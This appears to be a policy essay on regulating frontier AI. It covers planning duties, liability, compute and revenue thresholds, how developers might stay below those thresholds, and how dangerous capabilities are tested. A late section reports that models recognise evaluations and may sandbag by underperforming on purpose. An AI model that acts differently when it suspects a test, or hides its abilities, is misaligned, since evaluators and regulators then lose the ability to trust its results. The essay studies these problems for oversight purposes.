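American chemical-safety rules combine a threshold with a duty to plan, much as many frontier AI laws do. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, responded with a 1992 rule for sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. These sites must analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. Coglianese and Lazer report that the rule covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for the government to design precautions for each.

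A Massachusetts programme shows that requiring companies to plan can work even if they don't have to follow the plan. Companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must study that use and write a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan. In one survey, about 80% of sites said they had implemented at least some of the projects they had identified.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) tested such laws more rigorously by comparing about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without them. Plants required to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than the others, but the effect disappeared after about six years. One likely reason is that companies made the cheap improvements first. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge that such strategies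 can help but are too unreliable to be the main means of environmental protection.

Companies had their own reason to follow these plans, since buying fewer chemicals saves money. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, because customers don't want a model that deletes their files. But safeguards against terrorists bring in little revenue, and they can annoy biologists who have legitimate questions. A duty to plan would probably achieve less for these safeguards unless the law also required developers to act on their plans.

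But a duty to act, like negligence liability, can discourage companies from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company that sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a problem and the regulator forces the company to spend $2 million fixing it, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company prefers not to do it. A law that makes AI developers fix the dangers they find therefore also has to require capability evaluations.

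### When plans become paperwork

American food law requires companies to write safety plans and follow them. In 1993, contaminated meat from Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and made about 400 other people ill. Inspectors had relied largely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which can't reveal bacteria. Under rules adopted in 1996, each meat plant must identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit at each one, such as a maximum temperature, and record whether it stays within the limit. Coglianese and Crum cite research that links this system to a fall in foodborne illness.

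Enforcement was much weaker than the design. The Food and Drug Administration, which applied similar rules to fish, could inspect each processor only once a year. In about half of its inspections, the production line it had chosen was not running, so inspectors could only read the records. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but many lacked the training to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound. Its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all their plants' plans. May describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001. Inspectors failed to act, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of disease.

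Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could inspect each one closely. According to May, American inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections of a typical nuclear plant with two reactors. At that rate, inspecting ten AI developers would take about 50,000 hours a year, which fewer than 30 full-time inspectors could cover. Finding 30 people who can judge whether a developer's tests are sound would be much harder than funding their salaries, particularly when the developers are trying to hire the same people.

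Plans can fail to reflect real conditions even where there are few sites and the stakes are high. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. BP's government-approved spill-response plan for the region listed walruses among the animals to protect, although no walruses live in the Gulf. Kierans and colleagues note that Japan's rules before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster let people overlook uncomfortable safety findings while complying with formal procedures.

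Approval of a plan is therefore weak evidence of safety. AI regulators would have less to compare a plan with than oil or nuclear regulators, who can draw on decades of engineering. Food regulators can also measure results. In the early 2000s, Americans suffered an estimated 76 million foodborne illnesses a year, enough for researchers to look for a change after a new rule. The Department of Agriculture also tests meat for salmonella, which helps it check whether the plans work. The nearest equivalent for AI is hiring skilled attackers to try to bypass a model's safeguards. This could show that a developer's plan has failed before anyone is hurt, but it would reveal little about dangers the attackers had not thought of.

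### Liability in medicine, nuclear power and building

Changes to state medical malpractice law offer a rare chance to measure whether liability makes people more careful. *First Do No Harm?* (Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod, 2008) compared American birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their laws at different times. When states capped damages for pain and suffering, doctors performed more procedures such as Caesarean sections, and more mothers had complications. Procedures and complications fell in states that stopped patients from collecting the whole award from a single rich defendant, such as a hospital, when several were at fault. Currie and MacLeod attribute this fall to doctors bearing more of the cost of their own mistakes.

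The study supports the prediction, central to Shavell's theory, that people take more care when they expect to pay for more of the harm. It also suggests that courts should think carefully about how to divide responsibility among an AI developer, a company that adapts the model and a business that uses it. If the developer always pays because it is the richest, the other two have less reason to be careful. The comparison is limited because AI developers have much less experience to learn from. Doctors deliver millions of babies in America every year and can learn which mistakes lead to lawsuits, but no AI developer has a comparable record of catastrophes.

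Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in the size of its possible accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American reactor owners' liability and requires each owner to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the owners must contribute, which raises the total available to about $16 billion. The cap helps victims get paid quickly. But in 2016, Japan's government estimated compensation for Fukushima at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, excluding the cost of dismantling the reactors.

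Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that nobody can say with confidence whether the liability cap made American owners less careful. Owners also stand to lose an expensive reactor, and federal inspectors watch them closely, so the industry's record can't show how AI developers would behave under a cap without similar inspections. A shared fund would also be riskier in AI. The United States can spread the cost of a nuclear accident over more than 90 reactors, but it has only a handful of frontier developers, and a disaster that discredited AI could impoverish all of them at once.

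It would be easier to copy the nuclear liability rule that a reactor's operator remains responsible for harm done by outsiders if its own security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to bear similar responsibility when people misuse their models. This would give developers a reason to protect their models' weights from theft, although courts would still have to decide how much security is adequate.

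New Zealand's leaky buildings show how insurance and liability can both fail when damage appears slowly. Private certifiers had to carry insurance, but insurers didn't leave the market until the crisis was public, which was too late to discourage bad certification. The law also bars lawsuits over building work after ten years. Mosley describes 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose defects were discovered in 2024. Their owners lost about NZ$26 million in property value and could no longer sue. Mosley argues that the time limit encourages builders to use cladding that lasts only ten years. In AI, a similar limit would matter most for developers that publish their models' weights, because people can misuse a downloaded model long after the developer has replaced it.

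## Data on computing power and company size as thresholds

Frontier AI laws mostly use a model's training compute and its developer's revenue to decide whom they cover. Both are much easier to establish than whether a model is dangerous, but they help only if they identify roughly the right models and companies.

### Why laws use training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, so they learn early whether a law will apply. Bommasani and colleagues add that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, and that data-centre operators may be able to check a developer's figure.

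Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the "scaling laws" behind this trend. As developers increase compute and data together, models get better at predicting text at a rate that researchers can roughly forecast. Models that predict text better have generally been better at useful work such as programming, although some abilities have appeared without warning.

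*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A company could use enormous amounts of compute to train a model that only makes videos, while a much smaller model might contain a great deal of information about viruses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed the second case by setting a compute threshold 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

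### The thresholds in current law

Biden's order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold when no model had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the number. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the threshold. In the table, fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, and distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

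| Law or bill | Compute line | Money test | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Developers can contest coverage; the European Commission can add models and change the line |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | For most duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A state department reports every year from 2027 on whether to update the numbers |
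| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Amendments in March 2026 removed a $100 million floor on compute cost and the coverage of distilled models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Compute cost above $100 million | Would also have covered large fine-tuned versions; a state agency could have reset the compute lines from 2027 |

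A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It can consider test results, the size of the model and its data, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

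The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed obligations for some other AI systems. The 10^25 threshold remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which is copied in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. That text also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

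SB 1047's drafters tried two ways of keeping their definition current. A May 2024 version covered any model above 10^26 FLOP and any model that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. As training methods improved, this version would have covered ever smaller models. The final version dropped the performance test and required a model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. This version would have covered less as compute got cheaper. If prices halved, a $150 million training run would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill.

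### Calculating a model's training compute

A model's training compute, measured in operations, is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trains on. Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

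| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula works well on real models. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the total at 3.8 × 10^25.

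Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that DeepSeek's later models also fell below California's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

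### How many models cross the lines

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. Three of the 33 were video generators.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models that developers release. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. These figures leave out obscure models and count all versions built on one training run as a single model, so regulators could have to deal with more.

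The growth is so fast because the compute used in the largest training run has been rising about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in 18 months, so a threshold that only the leading developer can reach today will soon be within reach of companies 18 months behind it. Maldonado objects that a definition meant for a handful of models will impose audits and reports on a couple of hundred, most of them nowhere near catastrophic risk. This objection is weaker for the state laws than for the EU's, because the state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, however many large models they train.

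Outsiders also have trouble telling which models have crossed a compute threshold. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A data-centre operator or an inspector with access to a company's records could estimate compute much more accurately, but without such a source the public depends on what developers choose to report.

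### Does compute still predict capability?

In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Many people had expected OpenAI's next big advance to come from a much larger training run instead. o1 beat every other frontier model at mathematics and coding, and a few months later the much smaller o3-mini matched it in both. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models probably fall below even the EU's computing threshold.

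Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and capability because they perform better when they have longer to think. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 200-billion-parameter model needs 4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it thinks for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute remains 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Capacity for this kind of work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

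Developers can also make a small model capable by distilling it from a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that a company could run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task. None of them would cross a compute threshold, but together they might be as dangerous as a single model that did.

Caputo argued in early 2025 that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains, partly because good training text was running short. If so, companies with less compute could reach the frontier by other means, and regulators would have more developers to watch. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about this, and developers are still spending heavily on compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Those totals include the cost of serving customers,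 so the amount spent on training is unclear.

Compute thresholds remain good at catching the most powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose such thresholds, concede that the leading models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold a legislature sets today. Thresholds are much worse at separating dangerous models from harmless ones among less powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to pick out developers for closer examination.

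### What counts as training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that lawmakers must answer when they set a compute threshold. One is whether to count the compute used to produce synthetic data, meaning training data that another model has written. Suppose that Acme, the imaginary developer, trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which were written by its own 1.2-trillion-parameter model. The training run takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and writing the synthetic data takes another 1.2 × 10^25. The small model is above the EU's threshold if the law counts both, but far below it if the law counts only the training run. The EU's Act counts both, according to one of its recitals, which are explanatory passages that precede the law itself.

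It may also be unclear whether compute from failed runs counts toward a threshold. Training often breaks down partway, and the developer restarts from a saved copy. If Acme plans a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and has to repeat a tenth of it, the total comes to 1.045 × 10^26. Whether Acme has trained a frontier model under California's definition could then depend on whether the repeated work counts. The same question applies when a developer uses a lot of compute on an experimental technique that turns out not to improve the model.

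Compute thresholds are even harder to apply to modified models. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model, but someone has to decide which ones do. One of the European Commission's (2025) research reports on the subject proposes looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed. This is closer to what regulators care about, but it loses the main advantage of using compute, which is that nobody has to test the model.

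Compute thresholds may become harder to apply to future models. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the compute used to serve customers might count as training. A company might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient training method, then use that method to build an equally capable model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that legislators would have to answer these questions clearly while the technology keeps changing, and that different states might answer them differently, though they don't think the questions are unanswerable.

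### Staying below a line

Each of these ambiguities gives developers a way to avoid coverage. A developer could leave synthetic data out of its compute total, describe a long training run as several shorter ones, or sell only a distilled model and keep the larger one for its own staff. The last method works less well under SB 53 because its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on release. A developer could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and use longer thinking time to make up the remaining performance.

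No public evidence shows developers keeping models just below a compute threshold to avoid a frontier law, but this would be hard to detect. Economists detected French firms stopping at 49 employees by finding a cluster of firms just below a legal threshold, and Epoch's compute estimates are too rough to reveal a similar cluster of models. The incentive is strongest for a company somewhat behind the frontier, whose next model would use about 10^26 FLOP anyway. The revenue test gives such a company another way to avoid regulation, because it is based on the previous year's sales. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train a very large model and still avoid most of SB 53's duties.

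Regulators could audit developers' training records to catch evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be expensive for both regulators and developers without making anyone safer. That seems too pessimistic, since an auditor who finds out how a company trained its model learns something useful about the model's risks. But an official who spends months disputing a FLOP count has less time to examine what the model can do.

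### Covering companies by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this with American financial regulation, in which a bank's size helps determine which rules it must follow. Drug regulation works product by product, which suits pills because they don't change after they leave the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if internal controls fail.

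Part of their argument is that many dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model. A company could have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but lacks secret biological knowledge, and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. The two might be safe separately but not together. A rule for companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. The company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems, whatever it called those systems.

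These are good reasons to give companies duties that cover all their work, but a law can impose such duties with any trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could impose company-wide duties on anyone who has trained a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and consider this a sensible intermediate step. The case for a spending trigger in particular depends on their claim that it would need updating less often.

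Spending by the leading companies has changed almost as fast as training compute. A threshold of $1 billion spent on compute, a variant they mention, would have excluded Anthropic in 2023, when it spent $433 million, unless it planned to spend far more the following year. Yet Anthropic was about to release Claude 3 Opus, a model above the EU's compute threshold. By late 2026 it was spending at about 40 times the $1 billion threshold. Still, an out-of-date spending threshold probably does less damage than an out-of-date compute threshold. The number of companies that can spend $1 billion a year on AI research is likely to grow more slowly than the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, and a company cannot get under a spending threshold by training more efficiently.

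The obvious way to evade such a rule is to divide the spending among several companies. But under existing American law, courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of evasion to be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading developers. A real spin-off would be harder to handle. If researchers left a large company with its methods and built a strong model for $200 million, the rule would not cover them, even though they had hidden nothing.

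Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and they advise against using ordinary measures of company size. Headcount, for example, would miss some leading AI developers and include large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI research spending would exclude those large firms but still miss some leading developers. Lawmakers could catch more of these developers by covering any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois instead apply most of their duties only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

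Neither kind of test would do much about models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack ability. If a closed model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, people may be able to download something similar about half a year later and modify it for very little money. A threshold might cover the company that published the weights, but not everyone who modifies them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, and they recommend investing heavily in making power grids and other essential systems harder to attack.

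### Letting an agency update a capability definition

Maldonado proposes that Congress tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to define frontier models by dangerous capabilities and revise the definition regularly. This would remove the most indirect step in the current laws. The definition would cover a small model with dangerous capabilities but not a large, harmless one.

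US export controls on supercomputers show why thresholds need regular revision. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years. An agency that could change only the number would have had the same trouble, so Maldonado's proposal would need to let the agency change the measure too.

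Agencies can be slow too, because an American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to write and update a definition, and can shorten the procedure. But a narrow grant of power might not cover the next change in technology, while a very broad one would invite a legal challenge.

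Lawmakers could also define frontier models by how little is known about them. American chemical law treats any substance missing from an official list as new, and a similar AI law could cover each model until regulators understood it. Someone would have to decide when a model was understood well enough, and the law would then stop covering it even if it was dangerous.

A capability definition would also apply only once a model exists, and it would depend on tests whose reliability is in dispute, so it works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. Developers can tell from the compute threshold, before training, whether they have duties, and the agency can later add dangerous small models and exempt harmless large ones. The text of the EU's Act already has this structure. But the power to update a threshold may go unused. The Act's compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP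 even though Grok-3 exceeded it by a factor of 46 in early 2025.

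## Experiments on measuring dangerous capabilities

An agency that defined frontier models by their dangerous capabilities would have to test models for those capabilities. Tests range from exam questions to trials in working laboratories, and their results need much more interpretation than a FLOP count does.

### How a capability evaluation works

Testers start with a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse the model and what that person can't do without it. Suppose Acme, the imaginary developer, worries about criminals with ordinary computer skills who want to cause a blackout. They can already buy stolen passwords, but they don't know how to get from a power company's office network into the machinery that runs a power station. Acme needs to know whether its model can do that for them.

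The testers then turn this step into tasks with clear results. Acme might build 20 simulated power-station networks and count how many the model breaks into. A written exam on industrial control systems would be cheaper, but a model can answer correctly and still fail at the attack. Acme could also watch novices attempt the task with the model's help. This test is closest to the actual danger, but it takes months.

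Next, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give it hacking tools, rewrite their instructions, allow it many attempts and use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They do this because criminals would also keep trying. Finally, they calculate a score and compare it with a threshold the company has already set.

Even a careful evaluation can miss a dangerous capability if nobody thought to test for it. If Acme never considers attacks on power stations, its tests can't show that its model can carry them out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

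### Thresholds in developers' own policies

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The companies worded their biological thresholds differently:

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
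|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with using the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause more harm on a severe scale than they could without generative AI |
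| G42, an Emirati company | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 matters because if a company compared each new model with the previous one, each increase in help could look small even as the total grew large.

A company that finds a model has crossed a threshold must add protections. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", such as one that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, needs them even during development. Eight of the twelve policies also described conditions for halting development.

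The thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks. By contrast, xAI and the start-up Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores.

Crossing a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk a model poses. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and the probability depends on much besides the model. Someone must want to do the harm, get access to the model, obtain materials and avoid being caught. If Acme offers its model through a monitored service while a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the two models pose very different risks. A dangerous capability can also be useful for defence. For example, a power company could use Acme's model to find weaknesses in its own systems. Crossing a threshold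 is therefore a better reason to require safeguards than to ban a model.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to test a biological threshold is to put novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 153 participants. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

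In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. With about 76 people in each group, that is a difference of one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

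This range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Because so few people finished the whole set, a trial of this size could reliably have detected only a large effect, roughly a tripling of the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't establish whether the models gave the "meaningful" help in OpenAI's threshold, because nobody has said whether a factor of 1.4 would be meaningful.

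The trial is still valuable as a check on cheaper tests. Early in 2025, OpenAI had assessed versions of its deep research tool that did not yet have safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The trial's results suggest that novices find it harder to use a model's information in a laboratory than such assessments might imply. But the trial took a summer to run, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released better models. It provides little reassurance about the models of December 2026, and a regulator that waited for a trial of each model would always be assessing outdated models.

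### Hacking skill and novel weapons

Testers can measure hacking much faster, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, but the results can be hard to summarise in one number. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

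A legal threshold for "hacking ability" would have to account for the difference between finding new flaws and exploiting known ones. Criminals can do a lot of damage with known flaws that power companies have been slow to repair, so a jump in exploitation alone could matter. If lawmakers chose a test that mostly measured the discovery of new flaws, they might conclude that little had changed.

It is even harder to test whether a model could help create weapons that don't exist yet. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons of these kinds. A trial like the one with novices is hardly possible at the higher level, because the participants would have to be experts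 and success would mean creating a new weapon. Anthropic therefore has to infer the model's ability from safer tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's verdict but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### Effort and tools change the result

A model may score low because it is weak or because it was poorly tested. Suppose Acme's model breaks into a simulated power station in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^50). Whether 5% is alarming therefore depends on whether a failed attempt would alert the power company, which the score doesn't measure.

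Outside testers often can't probe a model as thoroughly as the public eventually will. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on a model that Anthropic released in 2024, argued that testers with shallow access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would later draw out, since users have far more time and can try techniques invented after the release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. A law that accepts any evaluation as evidence would reward developers for weak testing.

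### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in nearly every case examined from its alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results won't predict what it does elsewhere.

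In a capability evaluation, the corresponding danger is that a model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging and which looks the same as a lack of skill. Testers can briefly train the model on the task, which may bring out ability that ordinary instructions do not. But this requires access to the model's weights, or at least to the developer's training systems, and few outsiders get either.

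### Scores rise faster than lawmakers revise rules

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The index measures ordinary work, not dangerous abilities, but it illustrates how quickly a capability threshold in a statute could become outdated. A threshold of 10% set in October 2025 would have been four times the best score at the time. Thirteen months later, two other models in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had also scored about twice that threshold. California's annual reviews of its own thresholds don't begin until 2027.

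Broader measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, around the time developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Some tests become too easy for the models they measure. An article reposted by 53AI reports that AI systems' scores on a benchmark for reproducing published research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks lasting at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Beyond that point, a test can show that a model is very capable, but not whether the next model is more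 capable.

A threshold defined by a danger stays useful longer than one defined by a test score. Helping a novice make a pandemic virus will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now, even if every model can do it. The test will need regular replacement, and an agency is better suited to that job than a legislature.

### A limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier.

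Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose it gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. It is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

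*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, a regulator could monitor that process without testing for hundreds of separate skills. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data, also avoids some of the problems with capability evaluations. The developer knows it as soon as pre-training ends, and nobody has to find the right instructions or tools to measure it.

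It also has an advantage over training compute, because it reflects better training methods as well as larger runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed far more. The figure is below the threshold in the three American state laws, although those laws also count some later training. Compute thresholds may therefore already be missing some leading models.

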